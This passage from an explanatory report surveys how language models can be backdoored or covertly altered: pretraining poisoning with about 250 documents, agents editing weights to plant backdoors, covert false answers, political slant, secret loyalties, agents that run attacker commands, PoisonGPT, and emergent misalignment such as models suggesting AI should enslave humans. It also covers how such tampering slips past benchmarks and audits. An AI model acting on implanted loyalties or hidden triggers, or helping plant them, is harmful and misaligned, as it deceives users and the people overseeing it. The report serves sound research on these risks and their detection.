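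Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained the models from scratch, at sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, calls it the largest study of data poisoning to date in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

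An attack that needs a constant number of documents is more worrying than one that needs a small percentage of the training text, because collecting more text doesn't protect against it. Suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens. An attack that needs 0.1% of the text would require 6,000 documents in the smallest of these datasets and 260,000 in the largest, so a larger dataset gives some protection. If 250 documents are enough for both, they would supply only about one token in every million in the largest dataset.

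The experiments tested about the simplest kind of backdoor, one that made the models produce gibberish when given a trigger. Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes Anthropic's own caution that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The main experiments were on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, but Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning tests. Mada cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a code model.

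Writing 250 documents takes little effort, but getting them into the training set may take a lot more. Expert Insights notes that large developers often curate their data.

A follow-up from November 2026 tested a more dangerous behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the activation condition was met, the largest agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test prompts, and it never did so in ordinary situations. Larger models were again easier to poison than smaller ones.

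The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the command. A model that produced the command in only 8% of its responses to every prompt would score about 93%. That rate is plenty for an attacker who hopes to break into one of thousands of machines, but too unreliable for one who has a single target and a single opportunity.

A tenth of a percent is also much more than 250 documents. In 100 billion tokens of training text, it comes to 100 million tokens, or 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. A smaller share may have been enough, but the experiment doesn't show that the 250-document result also holds for commands that an agent might run. An outsider would find it hard to place 100,000 documents where a careful developer will collect them, but an insider with write access to the training data could easily add them.

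### Skill

Mada worked alone, with ordinary tools and no special access, but still needed to know how to prepare training data and measure the result. That expertise is also becoming less necessary as AI agents take over the technical work.

*TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 planted backdoors in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The agents read the weights, worked out what parts of the model computed, and edited some of the weights directly, without training the model. The backdoors worked in 93% to 100% of attempts on content moderation (deciding whether an image is acceptable) and 78% to 100% on reading text in images, while accuracy on clean images held up. Bagchi says a person can get this result by "asking an agent to do it". *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing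 Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each backdoor cost under $30 and that the agents changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights.

The five models the agents altered were small, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and both tasks are much narrower than open conversation. The results therefore don't show that an agent can now train a political loyalty into a large chatbot on request. The agents also ran on commercial models from Anthropic, which could refuse such requests or monitor for them. This gives Anthropic some control over who can use agents this way, as long as no open-weight model can do the same work.

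### Open weights and commercial tuning services

All of these attackers except the data poisoner need a model they can change. The developer of an open-weight model never learns what a downloader trains it on, and the developer's safety training is easy to remove. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and were able to defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* says that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. These researchers were removing refusals, but an attacker who wants to add a hidden behaviour has the same full control of the weights and also works unobserved.

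With a commercial tuning service, by contrast, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training on its own computers. The customer can use the tuned model but never receives the weights. The provider can therefore inspect the examples, test the result and close the account.

In 2023 this arrangement offered little protection. Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its tuning service, using about ten examples and less than a dollar. OpenAI has replaced that model many times since, and providers now screen what customers upload. Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that such screening is incomplete (*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, 2025). Attackers also depend less on these services than they did in 2023. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the models Mada altered, matches GPT-4o's coding scores and runs on a high-end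 laptop.

An attacker who uses a tuning service still doesn't have the weights and so can't upload them to a public library. The tuned model reaches only people who use the attacker's own website or app. That doesn't hinder a firm that deploys its own chatbot, but it would stop a stranger who hopes that thousands of companies will download the model.

Some attackers can let the victim do the training. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned models, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's program. A company that downloads such a dataset to tune its own model pays for the computing, and has little reason to distrust the result because its own engineers produced it.

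### How tuned models spread

Anyone with an account can publish a model on Hugging Face, and many people prefer a stranger's version to the original. The clearest example is "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, found that more than 9,000 models had the word in their names in November 2026. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. In an undated talk, Casper put the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

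The 9,000 models equal less than 0.3% of the roughly 3.3 million public repositories in Düzgün's scan. The number still matters because anyone who wants a model that never refuses has to get it from somebody other than its developer. These users also expect the weights to differ from the original, so comparing the two would show changes whether or not the uploader had added something else. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user could tell if someone had also added a backdoor, but they do not report finding one.

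Popularity on Hugging Face is a weak reason to trust a repository. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a fake OpenAI repository had reached first place on the site's trending list. It showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers had probably inflated both numbers to make the page look trustworthy. The repository contained ordinary malware that stole data from computers, but the same method would work equally well for attracting users to a model with an implanted behaviour.

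The same case suggests that popularity increases an attacker's risk of being caught. A repository at the top of the list attracts security researchers as well as users, and this one lasted less than a day. The malicious models in Düzgün's scan had few downloads. An implanted behaviour might survive longer than malware because it contains no code for scanners to recognise. It would need to survive longer, because a company may take weeks to start serving customers with a model it has downloaded.

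### What stays expensive

Cheap demonstrations tend to implant behaviors that are easy to specify. Mada's marker is a single fixed line of code, which Mada calls a "toy example". Mada expects that an attacker could instead train a model to insert complex security holes, but did not test this. A researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025) about the 250-document study worried about a subtler fault, in which a model becomes less helpful to people who speak a certain language or show certain interests. An attacker would have to define "less helpful" across thousands of different requests and check that the model had learned it, and ten examples are unlikely to be enough for that. A secret loyalty that adapts to new situations would take an even larger training effort.

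Making a covert change reliable also takes more resources than these results suggest. In Mada's tests, every model printed the marker in all 613 responses about Linux kernel code and in none of the 328 others. But every prompt had the same form, a bug report with the faulty code and a request to fix it, and 463 of the kernel prompts came from just four files. Real users ask in their own words, over several turns, with other documents open. Lamerton and Roger's models became less dependable when an automated auditor ran the conversations. Zero failures in 328 tries is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a coding assistant that handled 10,000 unrelated requests a day would print the marker in the wrong place about 90 times a day, and a programmer would eventually ask where it came from.

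The attacker then needs users. As flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out, a tampered copy is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect anyone whose software is tied to the official release. The attacker therefore has to offer a reason to switch, perhaps better results on a specialist task, and hope that nobody inspects the model closely while it gains users. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but argued that nobody could yet detect such tampering reliably.

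A state or a large company can spend money to make adoption easier. It can fund a respectable-looking developer, publish several models without hidden changes and wait until people depend on them. An insider at an established developer, or a firm that runs a popular chatbot, already has users. Flyingpenguin notes that the provider of a hosted model can swap the weights at any time, and its customers would still see the same chat window.

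## What can be implanted: false answers, political slant, hidden loyalty and harmful acts

Some faults are harder to notice than others, regardless of how well the attacker hides them. A programmer who sees Mada's marker line knows at once that something is wrong. But no single answer reveals a model's slight bias toward one political party, because a fair model could have given the same answer.

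Banerjee separates sabotage, which makes a model less capable in general, from subversion, which gives it a specific malicious behaviour. Sabotage is somewhat easier to detect because it tends to lower benchmark scores. But Banerjee points out that some attacks could harm a model's performance in real use without lowering its scores, and that a lower score doesn't show what caused it. The online pharmacy's model is a case of subversion, since it handles refunds as well as before.

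Subversion takes several forms, which differ in how much a single instance gives away.

| Implanted behaviour | Example | What one instance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | A pharmacy's model gives wrong information about a vaccine | The error, to anyone who knows the truth or looks it up |
| Slant | A model describes one party's policies more warmly than another's | Very little, since a fair model might give the same answer |
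| Secret loyalty | A purchasing assistant favours one supplier | Nothing, unless the supplier's interests conflict with the user's |
| Harmful acts | A coding agent runs an attacker's program | Usually the harm itself, if anybody sees the act |

These kinds overlap. For example, a model with a hidden loyalty to a supplier might give false answers about a rival's products. How easy a fault is to spot also depends on who is looking. A security specialist may find a flaw in a program that its owner never would.

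### False answers

The trivia experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues covered geography, history, science, music and films. The researchers prepared five sets of training examples, each with false answers on one subject and true answers on the other four. They asked each tuned model 100 new questions on every subject. The base models answered about 97% of these questions correctly. The researchers counted a tuned model's answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the base model had answered the same question correctly.

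| Model | False answers on the chosen subject | False answers on the other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% |

The percentages are averages across the five subjects. GPT-4o mini gave more false answers than the larger GPT-4o, while Google's smaller model, Flash, gave fewer than Pro. These results can't reliably rank the models, because the researchers used different training settings for each and did not try to find the best ones. They expect that a more careful attacker could get higher rates.

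The wrong answers can be called deceptive because the gap between the columns is far too large to come from a general loss of knowledge, which would have affected all five subjects. Some of the 3% to 5% in the last column may come from falsehood spreading beyond the chosen subject, and some may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Anyone who asks about the right subject and checks the answers will quickly find the false ones. If a model gives false answers 65% of the time, someone who asks three unrelated questions has about a 96% chance of getting at least one. Some of the falsehoods in the training examples were obvious, such as the claim that the Amazon runs through Egypt. Others were only slightly off, such as the wrong year for Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody", and most people who ask for a date wouldn't notice the error because they don't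 know the right answer.

The tuned models' terse answers are another clue, though Vaugrante and colleagues put them down to training settings that another attacker could change.

The published version of the study, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2026), reports that targeted deception works beyond trivia, including in high-stakes fields and on ideologically charged subjects. Extending the attack from film trivia to vaccines is therefore easier than the first experiments suggested.

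A user can also catch a false answer by asking a follow-up question, if the model then contradicts itself. The researchers tested this with models they had instructed to deceive, rather than fine-tuned. When the instruction was hidden from the user, GPT-4o gave a false answer and then a consistent second one for about 34% of the questions it could normally answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for only 3%. Gemini's first answer was false more often than GPT-4o's (80% against 53%), but it usually told the truth when asked again. The researchers leave open whether a fine-tuned model would behave like either of them.

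They also tested whether training GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on false trivia changed their behaviour on unrelated subjects. They gave the models 150 prompts on topics such as religion and gender equality, and an automatic classifier estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader would be to find the responses toxic. The average rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. When asked for a comment about the importance of feminism, the tuned Gemini wrote that men are superior to women. Other researchers have also found that narrow training can change unrelated behaviour, and call this emergent misalignment.

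Toxicity did rise, but the scores reflect the models' worst responses, because the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and kept the most toxic. These models had also learned only from false examples, while those in the main experiment had learned mostly from true ones. A model that gives false answers on only one subject might not become as toxic.

False answers are more dangerous where people act on them. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could plant misinformation in a medical model by changing a small part of its weights. A doctor can at least check a claim about a drug against a reference book, but claims about recent events are harder to check because reference works may not cover them yet.

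In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), researchers planted claims of that sort through the feedback that users give on a model's answers. The model's agreement with the false claims rose from 34% to 80.7%, while its score on a short version of the MMLU exam went up by 2%. The rate was already 34% before tampering because small models tend to invent answers to vague financial questions. To tell tampering from ordinary error, an investigator needs to know how often the base model makes the same mistake.

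### Political and commercial slant

A model can be politically slanted even if its output contains nothing false. Its answers can list a politician's failures first, or describe one party's plan as "bold" and a similar plan from another party as "risky". Each choice is defensible on its own, so an evaluator has to collect many answers and compare them with those of a model known to be fair.

The smaller the slant, the more answers an evaluator needs to detect it. Suppose a fair model is unfavourable to a politician in 10% of its answers and a slanted one in 20%. An evaluator would need about 200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the slanted model's rate is only 15%, the evaluator needs nearly 700 from each. An ordinary user is unlikely to ask even 200 questions about one politician.

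Sentiment steering trains a model to take a favourable or hostile tone towards a chosen subject while still doing its task. Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov demonstrated an early form in *Spinning Language Models* (2022), with models that summarised, translated or continued a text. When the text mentioned a name the attacker had chosen, the output took on the attacker's preferred sentiment, but otherwise the models worked normally. Training rewarded them for doing the task well and, when the name appeared, for expressing that sentiment.

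Their scores on standard measures of summary quality held up because those measures count how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, and a few loaded adjectives barely change the count. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned that the technique could support "propaganda-as-a-service", in which a customer pays for favourable machine-written text.

Two years later, *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to models that follow instructions. A model tampered with in this way behaves as if every question about Joe Biden came with an added instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively". The share of answers about Biden that were negative rose from 0% to 40%.

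This slant is crude enough that five answers about Biden would have had a 92% chance of including at least one negative one. But a fair model will also report criticism of any politician, so a negative answer is not suspicious in itself. It was evidence of tampering here only because the researchers knew that the untampered model had given none. A company that downloads a slanted model from a stranger may not have an untampered version to compare it with.

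Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Newer examples include a model in the AuditBench collection that opposes AI regulation, and Vaugrante and colleagues have extended their attack to ideologically charged subjects. Their work concerns deception, which is only part of the problem. A count of false answers would miss a model that told the truth about every candidate but left out one candidate's achievements.

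Commercial slant can be easier to measure. If a model inserts unrequested advertisements, an evaluator can search its answers for the product's name. The slant is harder to measure when the model recommends one brand of painkiller a little too often, because the evaluator has to decide how often a fair adviser would recommend that brand.

Banerjee gives the example of a government whose employees all do their policy research and intelligence analysis with a model that subtly favors the Chinese Communist Party. Repeated questions on political subjects should expose a preference that broad, but might miss a slant confined to one subject, such as a single trade dispute. Evaluators would find the narrower slant only if they thought to ask about that dispute and asked often enough.

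### Secret loyalty

A backdoor with a fixed trigger follows a rule the attacker wrote in advance, such as producing a specific behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. With a secret loyalty, the attacker decides only whom the model should favour, and the model has to infer when that party's interests are at stake and what would help.

Suppose a model is secretly loyal to a government minister. It might soften a report on corruption when one user asks for a summary, argue against a vote in parliament when another asks for advice, and leave a weakness in the software that counts party members' ballots when a third asks for help with the code. The attacker need not have foreseen any of these requests. The third user may never mention the minister, so a search of the conversations for the minister's name could miss the sabotage of the ballot software, the most serious of the three acts.

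A model slanted in the minister's favour would speak warmly of the minister whenever the name came up, even in conversations that affect nobody's career. A loyal model could criticise the minister freely in such conversations and act on its loyalty only when it mattered. An evaluator who measured its tone would then conclude that it was fair.

A backdoor can also benefit a person without making the model loyal to them. Banerjee describes a model that drops its safety restrictions for anyone who enters a password, and would then help them with almost anything, including a biological weapons attack. A thief who steals the password gets the same help as the person who planted the backdoor. Stealing a password would not redirect a loyal model, because it acts for its beneficiary even when somebody else is giving the instructions.

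A loyalty can go unnoticed for a long time because most work involves no conflict of interest. For example, a purchasing assistant that is loyal to one supplier might compare 1,000 pairs of bids a year. The supplier bids in 100 of these comparisons, and in 80 of them one bid is clearly better. If the assistant picks the better bid in those 80 and favours its supplier in the 20 close ones, the supplier wins perhaps ten more contracts than it should. Because the bids were close, a manager who reviewed all ten decisions would find a sensible reason for each.

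An auditor who suspected that the assistant was loyal to a particular supplier could give it the same two bids twice, with the suppliers' names exchanged the second time. Apart from random variation, a fair assistant would recommend the same bid both times, while a loyal one would tend to recommend the same supplier. The test is simple, but it depends on suspecting the right supplier, a difficulty Lamerton and Roger had with political beneficiaries. It also works only if the assistant behaves in the test as it does at work.

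An attacker would find a loyalty much harder to train than a fixed trigger. Training examples can show exactly what the model should do when the trigger appears, but they can cover only a few of the situations in which a loyalty might matter, so the attacker has to hope that the model generalizes from them as intended. It might learn only to praise the beneficiary, which would reveal the loyalty, or to help anyone who holds a similar office.

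Nobody has yet shown a model with the open-ended loyalty that worries Banerjee most. The loyal models in AuditBench and in Lamerton and Roger's study are useful for testing detection methods, but they don't show whether a model would pursue its beneficiary's interests in situations unlike its training examples.

### Harmful acts by models that write code or use tools

A model that just produces text can do harm only if somebody acts on what it writes. An AI agent can run commands, change files and send messages by itself, so the damage may be done before anybody reads the output. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can read a company's files could send them to an outsider, and one that manages servers could delete data or install a program that lets intruders in.

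Banerjee also mentions insecure code and harmful medical advice, and imagines a military drone that works normally until its camera picks up a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to attack. Such acts are usually obvious once they happen, but their cause may not be, since a drone that fails to attack could just be faulty.

Insecure code is the exception, because a harmful program can look like a good one. In every test, Mada's five altered models repaired the security flaw they were given, even when they also added the marker. The marker looked like a leftover debugging statement. Mada observes that a reviewer who checked only whether the original flaw was gone would have approved the change.

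The models added the marker because they recognised Linux kernel code by its file names and style. They were not responding to a special phrase, so a reviewer could not have found the trigger by searching the text. The unaltered models never produced the marker, which confirms that the added training caused it. A real security hole would be harder to write than the marker, because it would have to fit the surrounding program and still let an attacker in.

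Banerjee imagines what a capable attacker might do with such a model in 2028. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then adds subtle bugs to software that it recognises as American. The bugs are no more frequent than those in ordinary AI-written code. The developer takes nine months to discover the tampering, and by then nobody can tell which programs written in that time are safe. Banerjee admits that testing before release might well expose a condition as broad as "American software".

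The scenario shows that a harmful act can be as hard to recognise as a political slant. Programmers make mistakes too, so a single bug doesn't show who caused it. If a clean agent leaves a security flaw in 5% of its changes and a poisoned one leaves a flaw in 7%, an investigator would have to review about 2,200 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and each review might take a specialist an hour.

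Malicious commands are easier to recognize than malicious bugs, because an agent has no legitimate reason to download a program from an unknown server while tidying a folder, and a log of its actions will record the download. In Microsoft's study of edited weights, an agent on a routine task downloaded and ran an attacker's code. Pogorelec notes that the code ran with whatever permissions the agent already had.

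*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text led the largest agent to produce the attacker's command for about 92% of the test prompts. The attack still sometimes succeeded when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. In 100 billion tokens of training text, that would be about 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, compared with 100,000 at the 0.1% share. An outsider could plausibly write and publish 500 documents, although the success rate at the lower share may have been small.

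Minnich and colleagues warn about poisoned datasets and models. Coding agents can also pick up harmful behavior from recordings of another agent at work, which developers often use to train them. These recordings contain the tasks, the commands and the results. If somebody has tampered with the computer system where the first agent works, its recordings may include harmful commands, and the new agent can learn to repeat them. A developer who checks the tasks carefully might still miss the harmful commands, since a recording of a long job can contain hundreds of commands.

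Agents also exchange messages, and Banerjee suggests that a backdoor could spread through these messages like a computer worm. If millions of agents run on the same backdoored base model, one triggered agent could include the trigger in its messages and activate the next. Banerjee offers this as a quick thought and has not fully tested it. The trigger would also appear in many messages, where investigators could find it once they looked.

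## How a model can change on one subject and stay fluent on the rest

An implanted behaviour is useful to an attacker only if the rest of the model works as usual. The online pharmacy would soon stop using a model that mishandled refunds, and a garbled claim about a vaccine would convince few customers. Attackers start from a model that already writes well, so they get much of this without extra work. But the same weights produce the answers on every subject, so a change meant for one can spread to others. Several teams have found that narrow training can make a model misbehave so widely that users would probably notice.

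### Why the writing survives

A model learns grammar, facts and ways of reasoning from an enormous amount of text before anyone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning mostly leaves these intact because it changes the weights mainly in response to tokens in the examples that the model predicts poorly. The push towards each token is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it.

One false answer in Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia experiment was that the Amazon runs through Egypt. Suppose the base model gives "through" a probability of 0.9 and "Egypt" 0.001 at their places in the sentence. The training push on each word is one minus its probability, so it is 0.1 for "through" and 0.999 for "Egypt". Training therefore mostly changes the model's prediction of the word that makes the sentence false, and hardly changes the grammar around it.

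A convincing falsehood also draws on what the model knows. To give a believable wrong year for a song, a model needs some idea of when the band was recording. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "superficial alignment hypothesis" from 2023, which holds that alignment training mostly teaches a model the form its answers should take and leaves its decision-making largely unchanged. If that is right, malicious fine-tuning may also redirect a model's abilities without damaging them.

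Fine-tuning does not by itself keep the change on one subject. The weights that make "Egypt" more likely also help produce other answers about rivers, so changing them can damage those answers. If the training set includes correct answers about other rivers, the software counts any such damage as an error and corrects it. Training then settles on weights that give false answers on the chosen subject and ordinary answers elsewhere.

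*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small network trained on one set of data and then another. Without a safeguard, the second round badly damaged what the network had learned in the first. When the researchers added a penalty for diverging from its earlier predictions on the old data, the network kept those predictions and still learned the new material. The research was meant to help honest developers, but the penalty works the same way for an attacker. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on harmful examples interleaved with ordinary ones behaved better on general subjects and still learned the harmful task.

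A model does not always stay fluent after narrow fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets, including insecure code and bad financial advice. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, by between 0.1 and 26.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, yet it gained a point on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. A company that looked only at those tests would have thought the model had improved slightly. The researchers did not try to preserve coherence, so a careful attacker would probably preserve more of it.

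### Why the usual measures barely move

Suppose an attacker's training cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 30% on 100 questions of a 14,000-question test, and leaves the other answers as they were. The total score changes by:

(100 / 14,000) × (30 − 90) = −0.43 percentage points

Honest fine-tuning could easily move a score that far. Six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues trained changed by up to 1.7 points on the skill tests, averaged over the datasets. An evaluator who looked at the score for the affected subject alone would easily see the 60-point fall, provided the test scored that subject separately.

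KL divergence and perplexity dilute a narrow change in the same way. On text written by the base model, the two are linked by a simple formula:

perplexity of tuned model = perplexity of base model × exp(KL)

A divergence of 0.0043 nats therefore raises perplexity by about 0.4%, for example from 10 to 10.04. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models diverged by less than 0.006 nats on ordinary conversations, so by this formula their perplexity would rise by at most 0.6%. Both measures are averages, so a large change at a few positions can have little effect on them.

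A small divergence does limit how much a model's scores can change, but the limit is loose. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for a score between 0 and 1:

change in average score ≤ average of √(2 × KL)

Here KL is the divergence from the tuned model to the base over a whole answer. At 0.0043 nats per token, a 50-token answer has a divergence of 0.215 nats, so the average score could change by as much as 66 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of prompt included in the average.

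*RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's divergence on the task it was trained for predicts how much of its earlier learning it forgets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) checked this finding on larger models and got mixed results. On one of its two datasets, greater divergence often went with less forgetting, although each comparison used only six results. Even if the finding holds, the pharmacy couldn't use it to estimate the damage elsewhere, because it doesn't know what the attacker trained the model to do.

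### PoisonGPT

The best-known demonstration of a narrow change is PoisonGPT, a copy of GPT-J-6B altered to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin imagined a school using it to teach history, where a student who asked about the landing would get the false answer and have no reason to distrust the chatbot's other answers.

They edited the weights with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats part of the network as a store of facts, where the model's internal representation of a subject calls up information about it. The software calculates a small correction to one matrix so that "first man who landed on the moon" calls up "Yuri Gagarin". The correction has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter, but the software computes it directly for the chosen fact.

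According to Huynh and Hardouin, the model remained accurate on every other prompt. Their evidence was a correct answer to a second question and the 0.1% difference on ToxiGen, the toxic-language benchmark, which is thin support for such a broad claim. They could have tested it better by asking about related facts, such as what Neil Armstrong is famous for or whether Gagarin ever left Earth orbit.

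*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, gives some reason for doubt. It lists several ways edits go wrong. The model can lose fluency, fail to apply the new fact when the wording changes, or start treating the subject as a different kind of thing, which the paper calls "essence drift". For example, after an edit linking the video game Sonic Drift to Microsoft, the model sometimes stopped treating it as a video game. ROME still had fewer such failures than the other methods it was compared with.

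*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found a more serious fault in the original software. When researchers made many edits to GPT-J one after another, a single bad edit could wreck the model. A corrected version made 5,000 edits without this collapse. PoisonGPT needed only one edit, and its ToxiGen score suggests that the edit did not wreck the model. But an attacker who wanted to rewrite everything a model says about vaccines would need many edits, and PoisonGPT does not show how well those would have worked at the time.

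The deception was also milder than the lookalike account name suggests. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, though it did not mention the false fact. People downloaded the model just over 40 times, and Huynh believed they knew about the tampering and wanted to study it. A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Vice that the framing served as an advertisement for the researchers' company, but agreed that the best methods for examining models could miss important parts of their behaviour.

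### When narrow training spills over

In January 2026 Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* that narrow training can instead change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to Nature Asia's summary of the research, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, some suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

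Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code alone was not responsible. Other models were trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. These models showed no broad misalignment either, which suggested that the implied bad intent mattered more than the code itself.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) have since qualified the second result in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, which the earlier questions lacked. The educational setting had limited the misbehaviour to questions with such cues rather than removing it.

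Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. At that rate, somebody who asked 50 such questions would still have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. But few pharmacy customers would ask the kind of question used in these tests, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

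Misalignment can also stay dormant until a trigger appears, in which case the model has a backdoor. Dorothea Kolossa of the Technical University of Berlin, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, notes that keywords can set off the misalignment described in the *Nature* paper.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). A version of GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is awkward for an attacker, who would normally prefer subtle falsehoods because customers are less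 likely to spot them.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to an internal pattern they call a "toxic persona". Raising its activity made an ordinary model misbehave, and lowering it made the tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to similar patterns in other models and found recurring stories of villains and domination. On this account, training on bad advice changes a model's behavior on other subjects because it strengthens a character the model already learned from the text it was first trained on.

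Many models do not show this spillover. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between spillover and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they did not test the range where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the strongest effect. The two newest models in their collection changed least, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. They suspect that its unusual design may have limited how much of the network the LoRA adapter could alter.

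### What decides between confinement and spillover

A model trained only on false answers about films could learn to answer falsely about films or about everything, because both lessons fit the training set equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the broad lesson is also easier to learn. Adding true answers about history and music rules out the broad lesson. This probably explains why Vaugrante and colleagues' models stayed mostly truthful outside the chosen subject when their training included true answers, while models trained only on falsehoods became more toxic.

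Dubiński and colleagues tested how well such contrasts work. They trained GPT-4o on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous recipes for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, matched the original model's. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The same question about a road trip produced no misaligned answers.

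The misbehaviour had spread from recipes to conversation, but only when the conversation touched on fish or the sea. If an attacker used contrasting examples to train the pharmacy's model, it might likewise give odd answers about other injections and normal ones about deliveries. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that contrasting examples can also strengthen the link between a behaviour and the condition that triggers it.

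A model can sometimes learn to limit misaligned behavior to a particular cue without seeing benign examples for contrast. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three open-weight models only on harmful examples that all shared a cue. When the cue was absent, the misalignment almost disappeared in models trained on medical advice, but a good deal of it remained in those trained on financial advice. Saxena suggests that training cannot easily separate ideas such as risk and return from other subjects because they are part of so much general knowledge.

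| Training examples | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes and ordinary recipes (Dubiński and colleagues) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code and ordinary chat (Dubiński and colleagues) | Under 0.4% | Up to 25% |
| Harmful medical advice with a cue (Saxena) | 0% to 1% | 12% to 23% |
| Risky financial advice with a cue (Saxena) | 6% to 16% | 21% to 40% |

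The first two rows are for GPT-4o and the others are for much smaller models, so the rates can't be used to rank the methods. But in every row, a tester who never used the cue would have underestimated the problem.

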